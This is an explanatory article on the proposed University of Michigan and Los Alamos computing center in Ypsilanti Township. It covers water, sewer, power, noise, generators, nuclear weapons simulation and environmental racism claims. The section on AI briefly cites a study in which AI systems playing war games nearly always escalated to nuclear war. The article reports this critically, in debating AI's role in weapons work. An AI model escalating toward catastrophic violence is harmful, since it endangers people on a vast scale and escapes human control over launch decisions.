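A rough calculation suggests that the latest figure is the most realistic. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 100 megawatts by evaporation alone would take about 950,000 gallons a day. A center that ran somewhat below full power, or gave off part of its heat without evaporation in cold weather, could plausibly use 650,000. But 200,000 gallons would remove only about a fifth of the heat. YCUA was working from partial plans and may have considered only a small first phase.

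A water utility has to build for the hottest days. Evaporative cooling systems at data centers often use 6–10 times as much water on those days as on average, a University of California, Riverside team found, according to WaterTechOnline's *Data center cooling plans require peak water estimates*. If 650,000 gallons were only the average, the computing center would use 4–6.5 million gallons at its peak, or roughly half of YCUA's spare supply.

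That can't happen here, because the heat the center produces limits how much water it can evaporate. The much larger swings probably come from data centers that use hardly any water for most of the year. Even on the worst day, the center should need no more than about 1.2 million gallons, including the water that cooling towers drain off to stop minerals from building up. That is still almost twice the published maximum. The Riverside team recommends that developers report their peak use, and YCUA has good reason to ask the university for that figure.

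YCUA has enough water by either number. Ceccio told The University Record that it has 8–10 million gallons a day to spare. Blackburn similarly told WEMU in 2025 that only a development using that much would strain the system, and that the center would probably require no capital improvements. Blackburn has since told Planet Detroit that capacity could be affected, but was talking about several very large data centers together.

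The center would still use a lot of water compared with many commercial data centers. A large Meta site in Georgia has needed up to 500,000 gallons a day, WYSU (2025) reported, and an Amazon data center in Ohio used about 350,000 on its peak day, by a local estimate. In Virginia, a state commission found that 83 percent of data centers used no more water than a large office building. An industry representative told WYSU that most data centers there used less than 10 million gallons a year, which the university's center could use in 16 days. But some data centers use over 5 million gallons a day, according to a commentary from the university's environment school. The university often points out that the center would use much less electricity than commercial data centers do, but it can't make the same claim about water unless it stops using evaporation for cooling.

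### What would reach the sewers?

Township attorney Doug Winters is more worried about the sewers than about the water supply. He said that "sewer capacity is really finite" and would determine whether other development could occur (Finch, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township Seeks Utility Pause for Data Centers*). The sewers are the nearer limit. Blackburn estimates that the treatment plant can take another 4–5 million gallons a day, about half as much as the spare water supply.

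Water that evaporates during cooling never reaches the sewer. The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority was therefore wrong about evaporative cooling when it wrote in its April resolution that each gallon used by the largest computing facilities would need wastewater treatment. It also wrote that these facilities may consume 5 million gallons a day, which is nearly eight times the university's highest estimate for its center. If the center used 650,000 gallons a day, perhaps 500,000 would evaporate and 150,000 would go to the sewer, taking up 3–4 percent of the treatment plant's spare capacity. A closed-loop system would send even less water to the plant.

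The concern about what is in the water is more reasonable. Evaporation leaves minerals and any treatment chemicals behind, so a cooling tower drains water that is warmer and more concentrated than what went in. YCUA plans to study the composition and temperature of such wastewater. Reclaimed water would make the problem slightly harder to manage, because it usually starts with more dissolved salts and the towers would have to drain more often. Under YCUA's text, the halt on new service lasts at least 12 months and remains in force until the studies are complete, so it may not end in April 2027.

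The studies could also help with the choice of cooling system. The Riverside team suggests that data centers use water cooling when the power grid is strained and dry cooling when the water system is strained. YCUA has plenty of spare water, while DTE, the electric utility, plans new power plants. This favors evaporative cooling in Ypsilanti Township, ideally with reclaimed water, even though residents' complaints have pushed the university toward the closed loop. The university also has its own reason to prefer evaporation, because it plans a fixed maximum of 100 megawatts and power used for fans would leave less for the computers.

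### The Huron River

The university promises "no impact to the Huron River" on its project page, because the center will not draw water from the river or discharge any into it. This is sound as far as cooling is concerned, since YCUA's water comes from the Detroit River and the university would send its used cooling water to the sewers.

The Detroit River is Great Lakes water too, as a reader who commented on Ceccio's interview objected, but it carries about 1.4 million gallons past Detroit every second. The center's highest estimated daily water use equals about half a second of that flow. The objection is stronger against dozens of large projects together than against this one.

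The building could also affect the Huron River through stormwater runoff. The site borders the river and a public park, according to Michigan Public, and rain that now soaks into the ground would run off roofs, roads and parking lots. An inch of rain on 25 acres of hard surface produces about 680,000 gallons of runoff, slightly more than the highest estimate of a day's cooling water. The runoff would carry dirt and road pollution unless the university held it back and filtered it. The risk is probably greatest during construction, when crews have stripped the plants from the soil.

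Before the university chose the site, Rebecca Esselman, who directs the Huron River Watershed Council, a local conservation group, argued for using an already developed site rather than clearing forested wetlands, Longoria (2026) reports in *Huron River Watershed Council shares concerns over proposed U-M data center*. Those wetlands slow runoff and trap sediment, so losing them would leave the river less protected. Grasso told Dingell in July that the university was working with the council on water management, but didn't say that the council had dropped its objection.

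It isn't clear how much of the site the university would disturb. In February Ceccio said that it would develop a third of the property, or about 41 acres. The university now promises to preserve about 80 percent as green space, which would leave about 25 acres to develop. It may have made the layout more compact. But it mentions landscaped grounds and walking paths in the same sentence, and if it is counting those as green space, the two plans may be much the same. Lawns don't protect a river as well as forested wetland does.

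The university also plans to keep the waterfront undeveloped and to put the buildings near Textile Road, away from the parks. The state's environment department must review and permit the university's stormwater and wetland plans, so it can enforce some of the promises about runoff. Most of the university's other commitments can't be enforced this way. Residents and officials have stressed the difference between voluntary commitments and enforceable standards, according to *Data Center*, a page by the Michigan environmental group Ecology Center.

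### How much electricity?

If the center ran continuously, it would use 438 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at 50 megawatts, its opening size, and 876 million at 100 megawatts, its full size. The average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Michigan Public (2025), or about 11,000 a year. The center would therefore use as much electricity as about 40,000 homes when it opened and 80,000 at full size.

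The Ann Arbor Observer counts 23,458 households in the township. The center would at first use about 1.7 times as much electricity as all of them together, and eventually about 3.4 times as much. These figures assume that the supercomputers run at their maximum all year, which makes them a little too high, and that Michigan homes use as much electricity as the national average, when they use less, which makes them a little too low.

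The center would add about 1 percent to demand on a hot summer afternoon, when DTE's customers together draw more than 10,000 megawatts. By November 2025 DTE had signed up 1,400 megawatts of data centers and was negotiating for another 3,000. It also plans to ask regulators to approve two natural gas plants, with a total capacity of 2,100 megawatts, as coal plants retire and data centers open. The university's center would use the equivalent of about 5 percent of that capacity, though it is not the reason for the plants.

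### Would other customers pay for it?

DTE recovers its costs through the rates that the Michigan Public Service Commission approves. The commission adds up DTE's expenses, such as power plants, lines and fuel, allows it a profit, and divides the total among homes, businesses and industry. Grasso described this to Dingell as a "cost-of-service" model, in which each group pays the costs of serving it. He concluded that the center would cause no rate increases.

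His argument doesn't fully support that promise. A substation lowers the high voltage of transmission lines to a level that a building can use. By paying for one, the university spares other customers that expense and keeps the center from taking up capacity on the neighborhood's equipment. But the university doesn't pay in advance for the power plants and transmission lines that all customers share. The commission divides those costs by formula, according to how much electricity each group uses and when, and it can't trace every new plant to the building that made it necessary.

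The computing center could raise or lower other customers' electric bills. If DTE has spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps pay fixed costs that others would otherwise cover. If DTE has to build expensive new plants, the average cost rises and everyone may pay some of the increase.

Either way, this one center would have little effect on household bills. Suppose a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, or $250 million for 100 megawatts, and DTE recovers 10 percent of that each year. If the center paid none of that $25 million, each of DTE's roughly 2.3 million electric customers would pay about $11 a year. In practice the center would pay most or all of its share, so a household would probably pay an extra dollar or two a year at most.

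Residents have better reason to worry about the combined effect of DTE's data centers. Inside Climate News reports that data centers have raised residential bills in many communities and led utilities in Michigan and elsewhere to build fossil fuel plants or keep old ones open longer. In September, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, and environmental groups were asking for stronger protections in DTE's contracts for a 1,000-megawatt Google data center in nearby Van Buren Township, so that other customers wouldn't pay for its infrastructure.

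Such contracts can require a customer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Grasso mentioned long-term contracts in general but didn't tell Dingell whether the university had signed one. Los Alamos has not committed to the center, so without a required minimum, DTE could prepare for 100 megawatts and end up selling 10, and its other customers might have to cover the difference.

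The university's promise not to burden the local grid may be sound, but the university no longer offers to add capacity for the community. In its application for the state grant, it said that a third of the substation's capacity would go to the community, according to the Ann Arbor Observer. The project needed 110 megawatts at the time, which would have left about 55 for the community. The university now says that the substation will power only the center.

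### Where the electricity comes from

The university says it will reach net-zero emissions for the electricity it buys by 2027, and that it has secured enough solar power for the center's "academic energy needs". Those needs are only about a tenth of the center's total. Chris Kolb, a university vice president, said in 2025 that the university wanted clean energy for "at least our portion".

Los Alamos would use the other 90 megawatts, or about 790 gigawatt-hours a year. Renewable sources supplied less than 13 percent of DTE's power in Michigan in 2024. If the laboratory's share came from gas plants, which typically emit about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, generating it would emit roughly 300,000 metric tons a year, about as much as 70,000 cars. Emissions would be lower if DTE had built much more wind and solar power by the 2030s.

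The center's largest effect on the air would come from its electricity use, with most of the pollution released at power plants elsewhere. As the university says, an all-electric building doesn't produce smoke on its own site in normal operation. But when a building uses this much electricity, the pollution it causes depends mostly on how that electricity is generated. The university could offset most of this pollution by requiring Los Alamos, as a condition of the lease, to buy new clean power for its share of the electricity.

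### Would the neighbors hear it?

The university expects noise of about 40–50 decibels "from the facility itself", and says that at 800–900 feet it would be like a quiet indoor conversation. Neither statement is much use without knowing how far from the building the level would be 40–50 decibels. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the level were 50 decibels at 50 feet, it would be only about 26 at 800 feet, and the neighbors would almost never hear it. But if it were 50 at 800 feet, it would be about 62 at 200 feet, above the university's own limits.

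Those limits are 61 decibels during the day and 55 overnight, the same as on the university's Ann Arbor campus. An increase of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud, so the overnight limit allows noticeably more noise than the university predicts. A quiet residential street may be around 40 decibels at night. People there would easily hear a steady 55 decibels through an open window, and a constant hum can be more annoying than its decibel level suggests.

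Most of the noise would come from fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, so the estimate depends on which cooling system the university chooses, and it hasn't chosen yet. A closed loop would save water but need more fans than evaporative towers. Residents who persuade the university to use one might end up with a louder building, unless the university also spends more on quiet fans or sound barriers.

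The opponent Andy Melichar, who works in the data center industry, is skeptical of such promises. "I've been through beautiful data centers," he said at the September town hall, but "they're still loud, and they still have emissions". He was speaking from experience rather than measurements, and the sites he visited may have been larger or older. The university's project page doesn't cite measurements from an existing building either. The university already runs research data centers, and Los Alamos runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. Noise readings taken day and night at known distances from their buildings would be more convincing than a comparison with a conversation.

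### The backup generators

In his July letter, Grasso told Dingell that the center would not have noise sources "such as combustion engines", because it would be fully electric. But generators that burn fuel have combustion engines, and the University of Michigan's project page describes backup generators that burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute made from plant oils or waste fats. Grasso may have been thinking only of normal operation, but he didn't say so. Generator emissions are among the main local objections that Allnutt lists.

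The university has halved the center's planned backup power, from 20 percent of its load to a limit of 10 percent, or 10 megawatts at full size. Its earlier statement about evaluating sites, which gave the 20 percent figure, said the generators would run only for emergencies and "limited testing". Commercial data centers often back up their whole load because their customers expect service during a power cut. A research center can usually let a calculation stop and resume it from a saved copy, so it needs far fewer generators than a commercial site of the same size, which is an advantage for the neighbors.

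The choice of fuel helps the climate more than the local air. The university says the fuel cuts greenhouse gas emissions by up to 95 percent. A cut that large is possible because the carbon in the fuel came from plants or waste. The engines would still emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and some soot, though probably less than with ordinary diesel.

The amount of air pollution from the generators depends mostly on how long they run. If 10 megawatts of generators ran for 50 hours in a year, they might emit about three metric tons of nitrogen oxides without extra pollution controls. That would be a modest source for a township but could be unpleasant for people downwind during a test. The university could limit the problem by testing one engine at a time on weekday afternoons and fitting exhaust filters. It hasn't yet said how many generators it would install, where they would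 stand or how often it would test them.

### The unfinished studies

The university began its environmental studies of the site in September 2026 and expects to finish them in March 2027. The studies cover noise and vibration, air quality, ecology, water and stormwater, traffic, lighting and views, and historical and cultural resources. Giella said in late November that the environmental report was still in progress.

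The regents approved the construction spending about four months before the studies were due, so they voted without knowing how loud the center would be at the nearest house or how many acres of wetland it would affect. There was a practical reason for this order, because engineers need a fairly definite plan before they can predict its noise or runoff, and the university is designing the building at the same time as the studies.

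The university expects to settle the design between January and July 2027. It could still change the cooling system, the drainage and the position of the generators in response to the findings. The findings could rule out Textile Road only if the regents were willing to reopen their decision or the state refused a permit.

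## What nuclear weapons work would it do?

Los Alamos National Laboratory would use its part of the building mainly for classified work, including simulations of nuclear weapons. The simulations would help it check whether existing weapons still work, and very probably help it design new ones. The university and the laboratory have ruled out nuclear material, manufacturing and weapons storage at the site, but they haven't disclosed how much of the computing would be for weapons. None of the university's environmental studies will examine what the laboratory calculates there. Little evidence supports the township's warning that the center would become a military target.

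### Simulations instead of test explosions

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992 in Nevada, after more than 1,000 tests. The Cold War was over, the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and many members of Congress thought a halt would discourage other countries from developing nuclear weapons. Congress put a nine-month moratorium into a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly, and President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium. In 1996 the country signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions but never ratified it, so a president could still decide to resume testing.

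The United States still has about 3,700 nuclear weapons. Since nobody could explode one to see if it worked, the government started a program called stockpile stewardship. Scientists take old warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate the rest on computers. The program depended on showing that simulations could "credibly" replace nuclear tests, according to *University Partnerships*, an archived U.S. Department of Energy page.

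In a modern warhead, ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called a pit, until a chain reaction starts. The energy from that explosion sets off a second, much larger one. A full simulation has to follow the burning explosive, the metal flowing like a liquid under enormous pressure, and the neutrons and radiation, all over a tiny fraction of a second. Epperson (2026) writes in *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* that the laboratories also simulate more mundane things, such as how materials behave and how nuclear fuel decays.

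Decay matters because the weapons are old. Plutonium slowly turns into other elements, and each decaying atom damages the metal around it and leaves a little helium behind. The explosives and plastics change too. When engineers find such a change in a warhead, they can use a simulation to estimate whether the warhead would still explode as intended.

These calculations need supercomputers because the computer divides the warhead into small cells and works out what happens in each one, moment by moment. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows about 16 times. Cells a tenth as wide take about 10,000 times the work. Scientists also repeat a simulation many times with slightly different assumptions to see how uncertain the answer is.

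Scientists check their simulations against records of past nuclear tests and against new experiments. At Los Alamos, for example, giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode.

The laboratory's next supercomputers would probably go in New Mexico, not Michigan. In the July letter to Dingell, Grasso and the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, wrote that Los Alamos was already expanding its buildings there for those machines. It had no final plans for the ones after that, which the Michigan center could house.

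### Where AI comes in

The plan included AI from the beginning. The University of Michigan's *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024) describes Los Alamos's half of the facility as a place to work on "critical national security AI challenges".

Los Alamos National Laboratory has since explained in more detail what it wants from AI, but not which parts of the work it would do in Michigan. Its *Lab Agenda* for fiscal 2026 sets out a system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some would weigh evidence and come up with hypotheses, while others would write code, run series of simulations and design experiments. The laboratory also wants AI models that can design something by working backward from the desired result, and it lists "design for agile deterrence" among their uses. "Agile" seems to refer to speed, since one of the laboratory's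 manufacturing goals is to demonstrate by 2027 a faster way to get weapons technology from first design to production.

A simpler use is reading the records of past nuclear tests. Mason told ExchangeMonitor in January that these records are too "voluminous" for one person to absorb, and that large language models help the laboratory when it can run them on classified material.

The federal government has similar plans for all its weapons laboratories. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department published 26 challenges for the program in February, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Seven concern nuclear weapons and national security, as Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis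 Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports. Some of these are defensive, such as detecting smuggled nuclear material or tracing its origin. Others would use AI to search old test data, schedule and steer experiments, and link weapons design more closely with production.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was blunter about its aims. A week after Genesis launched, the agency's *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025) listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its tasks. Genesis can't be the reason for the Michigan project, which the partners had announced 11 months earlier. But it shows what the government now wants from laboratories like Los Alamos, and the center would give Los Alamos much more computing power for that work.

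Some opponents worry about a different use of AI. Coghlan, of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, told WEMU that AI was leading toward the "command and control of nuclear weapons", and has cited a study in which AI systems playing war games nearly always escalated to nuclear war. That finding is a good reason to keep AI away from launch decisions, but it has little to do with simulating the physics of a warhead. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of nuclear policy, told Scientific American that nobody in the military is proposing to let AI launch weapons. The university says the center would have no role in real-time operations.

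A more relevant risk is that AI might get the physics wrong. A model trained on thousands of simulations can give an answer much faster than a new simulation, but it is least reliable for designs unlike those it was trained on. Without test explosions, scientists would have fewer ways to catch such a mistake.

### What the partners have admitted

In October 2025 a reporter asked the university and Los Alamos whether weapons scientists would use the center's results in any way, and neither answered, according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*. Three months later Fitch, the laboratory's deputy director, said the "short answer" was yes. The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes his reason, that aspects of a nuclear weapon are "key to our simulation expertise". One of the two computers he described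 would handle restricted data for weapons research.

Fitch also confirmed that the work would include simulations related to plutonium pits, according to *Los Alamos confirms nuclear weapons research at proposed U-M data center* (Planet Detroit, 2026). *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (Salem, 2026) reports that a laboratory spokesperson repeated this in a February email. But at the end of March, the township's supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, was still complaining that the university would neither confirm nor deny pit research, according to *Ypsilanti Township to vote on resolution opposing Los Alamos facility* (Meerschaert, 2026).

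Pit research in Michigan would mean calculating how pits behave, with no plutonium in the building. Grasso and Mason promised Dingell that nobody would produce or store nuclear materials of any kind there, "now or in the future". Los Alamos makes the pits themselves in New Mexico and plans to produce at least 30 in 2028.

The letter was vaguer about the weapons research itself, saying it would be "reasonable to assume" that computing facilities supported by the laboratory's budgets contribute to nuclear security. The wording is odd because Mason runs the laboratory and wouldn't need to assume this. Ceccio, the university's project lead, was clearer in September, when he told Epperson that the center's primary purpose would be to continue the laboratory's classified work, including nuclear weapons research.

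In answer to a question about security on its project page, the University of Michigan says that facilities handling "sensitive information" are in specialized federal sites, not "university-based research environments". This is hard to defend, because the university says further down the same page that the larger part of the center would do classified research.

The share of the computing that would go to weapons is still unknown. Coghlan points out that $6 billion of Los Alamos's $7 billion annual budget pays for nuclear weapons work. Weapons would therefore probably take up much of the computing, but the budget doesn't show how much, because it also covers expensive pit production, and the laboratory has used its computers to study wildfires, the spread of disease and Arctic sea ice.

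The machine's speed is also undecided. The university gives the center's size in megawatts, while supercomputer builders measure performance in calculations per second. A spokesperson said the design phase would settle the figure, which is reasonable because installation is several years away. El Capitan, a weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, provides a basis for a rough minimum. It does about 1.8 quintillion calculations per second on about 30 megawatts. At the same efficiency, Los Alamos could have about three times as much computing power in Michigan with 90 megawatts. With the chips of the 2030s, it would have considerably more.

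### Old weapons or new ones?

The university describes the weapons research as maintenance. Its project page and Ceccio's February interview with The University Record refer to keeping the "existing" stockpile safe and reliable as it ages. When the university chose the site in August, it told Michigan Public that its nuclear weapons work with Los Alamos would include only modeling for this purpose.

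Two physicists who know the stewardship program told Epperson that this is out of date. Stewart Prager of Princeton University said that when the program began, official documents stated explicitly that the government would not use it to develop new capabilities. Simulations have since become good enough to help improve weapons and design new ones. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the program was now introducing a new design to the arsenal for the first time, with one of the new warheads. He also thinks the level of secrecy planned for Michigan suggests a "more aggressive approach" to weapons science.

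Ceccio didn't deny it. "It's all a continuum of activities," he told Epperson, with the aim of improving national security.

He is right about the tools. A program that can predict how a 40-year-old warhead would explode can also predict how a new one would, and the same people may work on both. But this undermines the university's description of the project, because if the two kinds of work are so hard to separate, the university can't promise that Los Alamos would do only one of them. The laboratory doesn't promise that either, and says in its agenda that its job includes designing, producing and certifying "current and future nuclear weapons".

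Prager and Spaulding are right that the purposes are different, even if the tools are the same. A government can tell its scientists to keep old warheads working and forbid them to develop new ones, which is roughly what Prager says the U.S. government did in the 1990s. The current government wants to keep the old warheads working and develop new ones.

Part of the argument is about what counts as a new weapon. Los Alamos is developing the W93, a warhead for the Navy's submarines that is due in the mid-2030s. The government calls it a new warhead but says its main nuclear parts will follow already tested designs, so supporters could describe it as careful modernization and critics as a new weapon. Most of the W93's design work should be finished before the center opens, so the center would matter more for later weapons.

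Prager goes further and argues that the United States may be violating the test ban treaty. This is doubtful, because the treaty forbids nuclear explosions, not computer simulations, and has never come into force. It is easier to argue that designing new weapons by computer goes against the treaty's aims, since its preamble says that ending tests should restrain the development of new types.

### Deterrence and the arms race

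The government justifies the work by arguing that nuclear weapons prevent wars only if other countries believe the weapons would work. Los Alamos says in its agenda that its science assures allies and adversaries that US warheads are reliable. It adds that the United States faces "a three-nuclear-peer environment for the first time", meaning it must now deter China as well as Russia. In a statement about Genesis that Los Alamos published, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said AI would help preserve "an unmatched strategic edge" over adversaries.

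Making sure that a warhead works helps deter an attack without increasing the threat to anyone. Seeking an unmatched advantage is a different goal, and it gives rivals a reason to build more weapons, which is how Coghlan and Prager expect an arms race to develop. The United States is already spending close to $2 trillion to overhaul its warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers.

Simulation also makes a return to test explosions less likely, which opponents of nuclear weapons should take seriously. The directors of the three weapons laboratories tell the president every year whether any problem with the arsenal requires a test explosion. If they lost confidence in their simulations, they would be more likely to say that one is needed. Trump has already said that the United States should resume testing.

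Coghlan told WEMU that the existing weapons are safe and reliable, and that new designs would either add uncertainty that can't be resolved without nuclear tests or tempt the government to resume them. This is a good argument against designing new weapons, but a weaker one against faster computers, which should reduce the uncertainty about any design. However, faster computers might also make designers confident enough to try changes they would otherwise have avoided, which would add uncertainty.

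He also says that the new weapons contradict the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament and have "never even begun". The United States and Russia did negotiate deep cuts, and the US stockpile is about an eighth of its size in the 1960s. But if the government is building weapons facilities that it expects to use until about 2080, as Coghlan says, that doesn't suggest it plans to disarm.

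One computing center would probably not make much difference to US nuclear weapons work. The president and Congress decide whether to build new warheads, and Los Alamos would go on designing them in New Mexico if Michigan turned it away. It might do so more slowly, since it says it is short of computing space.

### The moral objections

Some opponents don't want to take part in nuclear weapons work, whether or not stopping the center would change the arsenal. Nathan Kim, a doctoral student and an organizer with the graduate student workers' union, told Epperson that its members refuse to let their labor "fuel the U.S.'s military power over other countries". Kim says the project "should not be built anywhere". In an opinion article for The Michigan Daily, he argued that the university would be supporting new weapons even if it never assembled one.

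The university usually replies that research is "fundamentally different" from manufacturing. That is a good answer to neighbors who fear plutonium, but it doesn't address Kim's objection. The people who work out how a weapon should explode are at least as responsible for it as the people who build it.

The university also says that its own researchers would do open research in a separate facility. Fitch's account suggests that the two kinds of work would be less separate than that. He described a "loop", in which money for national security improves basic science, and what the laboratory learns from other research "spins into nuclear weapons". Rohde, the university historian, gives the example of a five-year, $15 million contract that Los Alamos gave the university in 2024 to develop better ways of simulating turbulent plasma, or very hot, electrically charged gas. The results could help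 people who study stars or fusion power, as well as people who model new weapons.

This argument also applies to a lot of ordinary physics, though. Anyone who rejects the center for this reason should probably also object to the university's existing contracts with Los Alamos. Kim answers that earlier projects are "just not comparable" in scale.

The City of Ypsilanti raised the moral issue before the township did. In October 2025, its council voted to oppose the center because of possible environmental harm and the center's links to "nuclear weapons modernization", and called for a permanent end to the project "in any form". Amber Fellows, the council member who led the effort, told 404 Media that nuclear weapons had directly affected her family in Japan. The council also decided to apply to join Mayors for Peace, an organization founded by a mayor of Hiroshima.

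The university has faced this kind of objection before. During the Vietnam War, its Willow Run Laboratories developed sensors that the US military used to detect guerrillas, and some staff went to Vietnam and Thailand to help. In 1968 the regents and the faculty approved a rule against contracts for research "the specific purpose of which is to destroy human life". They also restricted contracts that let an outsider decide whether researchers could publish. The university cut its ties to the laboratories in 1972, and Rohde argues that neither its research nor the country's security suffered.

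The 1968 rule might not have stopped the new center. Supporters would say that the specific purpose of a deterrent is to prevent killing, and that Los Alamos staff, not professors, would do the secret research. But the university would still own a building where most of the work was secret. That goes against the reason for the restrictions on publishing, which was that secrecy harms the search for truth.

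Rohde also recalls that in the 1960s the university's president, Harlan Hatcher, told the public that a new observatory would study "space vehicles in flight". Its actual purpose was to track ballistic missiles, and the staff joked about the cover story. Today's officials have been more honest, although they also prefer to talk about the computing center's civilian uses.

### Would the center be a target?

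In its March resolution, the township board warned that the center would turn the township into "a potential target zone", according to Bridge Michigan. Earlier that month, the township's attorney, Doug Winters, had noted to the board that Iranian drones had disabled Amazon's cloud computing servers in the Middle East, and argued that a weapons laboratory's supercomputer would be a more valuable target, as 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter* reports.

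The resolution's label for the center, "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk", sounds like an official rating, but the township came up with it. On the day of the board's vote, Stumbo told WEMU that the facility "is classified" that way. In June, less than three months later, Dingell used the same phrase when asking the university how it would protect residents given the project's "classification", which made the township's warning look like a government finding.

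Spaulding and Prager both told Epperson that an attack was unlikely. Their opinion is more credible because they are critical of the weapons work and have no obvious reason to reassure anyone about the center.

The comparison with the Middle East is poor. Iran could reach those servers because they were nearby, but Michigan is about 6,000 miles away, more than twice the range of any drone Iran is known to have. Attackers could smuggle drones in, as Ukraine did in 2025 when it hid them in trucks and struck bombers deep inside Russia. But Russia was using those bombers to attack Ukraine. Destroying a research computer would only delay work on future weapons and would not stop the United States from using the ones it already has.

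Lawrence Livermore has designed nuclear weapons since the 1950s and has some of the world's most powerful computers. It sits beside a California city of more than 80,000 people, and no foreign country has attacked the lab. In a full nuclear war, the Detroit area would be in grave danger with or without the center.

Spying and computer hacking are much more plausible than bombing. A foreign government would rather copy the laboratory's weapons data than blow up the center, and such a theft would be a national problem that the neighbors might never notice. Protest or sabotage at the gates is also possible. The university plans fences, cameras, guards and badges, and says its own police would provide security. But Grasso and Mason told Dingell that local police remain the primary responders at university buildings outside its usual area unless the agencies agree otherwise, and the agencies hadn't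 yet worked out such an agreement. The township therefore has a reasonable claim to help with policing costs, even if nobody ever attacks the center.

The warning has affected residents. Stumbo said in April that she was "terrified" of what would happen if the center came, and that some people had asked whether they should sell their homes, according to The Sun Times News. Nothing the township has published about the danger of attack would justify selling a house.

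## Are the claims of environmental racism and Native burials supported?

The evidence supports part of the environmental racism charge. The university chose a poorer and less white community than Ann Arbor for a project that would mostly serve Los Alamos, and gave that community little say. But nothing made public shows that officials chose the site because of its residents' race, and neither side seems to have published figures on who lives closest to it. Nobody has reported finding Native burials on the Textile Road site, but the university had only begun to hire an archaeologist by the end of October. Federal law might not require it to consult tribes until after the ground has been dug up.

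### What the charge means and who makes it

Environmental racism usually means that people of one race bear more than their share of pollution and other environmental harm. The term spread in the 1980s, after North Carolina put a landfill for toxic soil in a mostly Black rural community. Some people use it only when officials target a community deliberately. Others also use it when residents have less say than people elsewhere or end up with more of the harm, even if no one intended it.

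Critics of the computing center don't all mean the same thing by environmental racism. Township attorney Doug Winters made the charge on 11 August, the day the university chose the site. In WEMU's *U-M selects preferred location for Los Alamos facility site* (2026), he based it on the university's "lies" and its "arrogance" toward residents, which is mainly a complaint about how it made the decision. He later went further, telling Truthout that the university selected the site because it fits the definition of environmental racism. State Rep. Jimmie Wilson told the same outlet that the center was "a slap in the face" to a community of "mostly Black and Brown folks".

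Regent Paul Brown was more careful, objecting in an August statement that Giella quotes to the project "being shoved down their throats, in a way that looks like environmental racism". Allnutt (2026), in *‘What environmental racism looks like’*, reports that Brown joined a protest on 1 October where several speakers accused the university of targeting a neighboring community with more low-income areas and people of color. They said the project would add to the township's costs without substantially benefiting it.

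Some of the concern comes from inside the university. By March, nearly 900 employees, faculty and students had signed a petition to cancel the center, partly because of its effect on low-income communities, according to Planet Detroit. Michelle Martinez, who directs the university's Tishman Center for Social Justice and the Environment, gave a presentation at the township's panel on the night of the regents' vote.

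### Who would bear the burden?

The township is 30 percent Black and 7 percent Latino, according to the 2025 census estimates that Truthout cites. The Black share is about twice Michigan's. Income per person is $36,162, which is 31 percent below Ann Arbor's $52,339. The gap is probably wider among long-term residents, because Ann Arbor's average includes tens of thousands of students who earn very little.

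Wilson's description of the township is partly right. He said it was "almost about 50 percent non-Caucasian", which may be close if Asian and multiracial residents are counted. But Black and Latino residents together make up at most 37 percent, so the township as a whole is not "mostly Black and Brown".

The figure could still be right for the streets around the site, or it could be far too high. The township covers about 30 square miles, and people on the other side of it wouldn't hear the fans or see the building. Figures for the census blocks within perhaps half a mile matter most, but neither the university nor the township appears to have published them. The closest available evidence is the township's objection that the substation would stand 500 feet from low- and moderate-income housing, which is about income, not race.

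The neighborhood beside the rejected Willow Run site is better documented, and the information is awkward for the township, whose board asked the university in August 2025 to build there. At the time, Courtenay Hall of neighboring Van Buren Township pointed out that expressways encircle the area and that the airport adds to its pollution. Hall said the "working class and predominantly Black population" of West Willow lives in the middle of this. The Wayne Disposal landfill is also nearby.

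MiEJScreen, the state's environmental justice screening tool, combines measures of pollution with measures of how vulnerable residents are. Planet Detroit reported that it puts West Willow in the 85th percentile and the areas to its north in the 88th, meaning they score worse than most of Michigan. These scores don't cover Textile Road, and no one in the debate has cited a score for it, though either side could look one up.

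Willow Run would probably have been the worse choice by the test of unequal burden. The township had proposed it because the land was already industrial, but Hall replied that an area's existing industry is no reason to keep adding more. Officials who spent months recommending a site beside West Willow can't easily argue that the university's rejection of it was racist.

The site is across Textile Road from Ford's Rawsonville plant, according to Government Technology's *University of Michigan Reconsidering Data Center Location*. The university says the center would have about a fifth of the plant's footprint. The plant makes the center less out of place, but it also means that some neighbors already live with heavy industry.

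Data centers in Washtenaw County don't seem to go only to Black communities. The Barn, a much larger commercial data center, is in Saline Township, which is rural and mostly white. Its private developers wanted land and power lines, as the university did, but unlike the university, they weren't choosing between their own prosperous city and a poorer neighbor.

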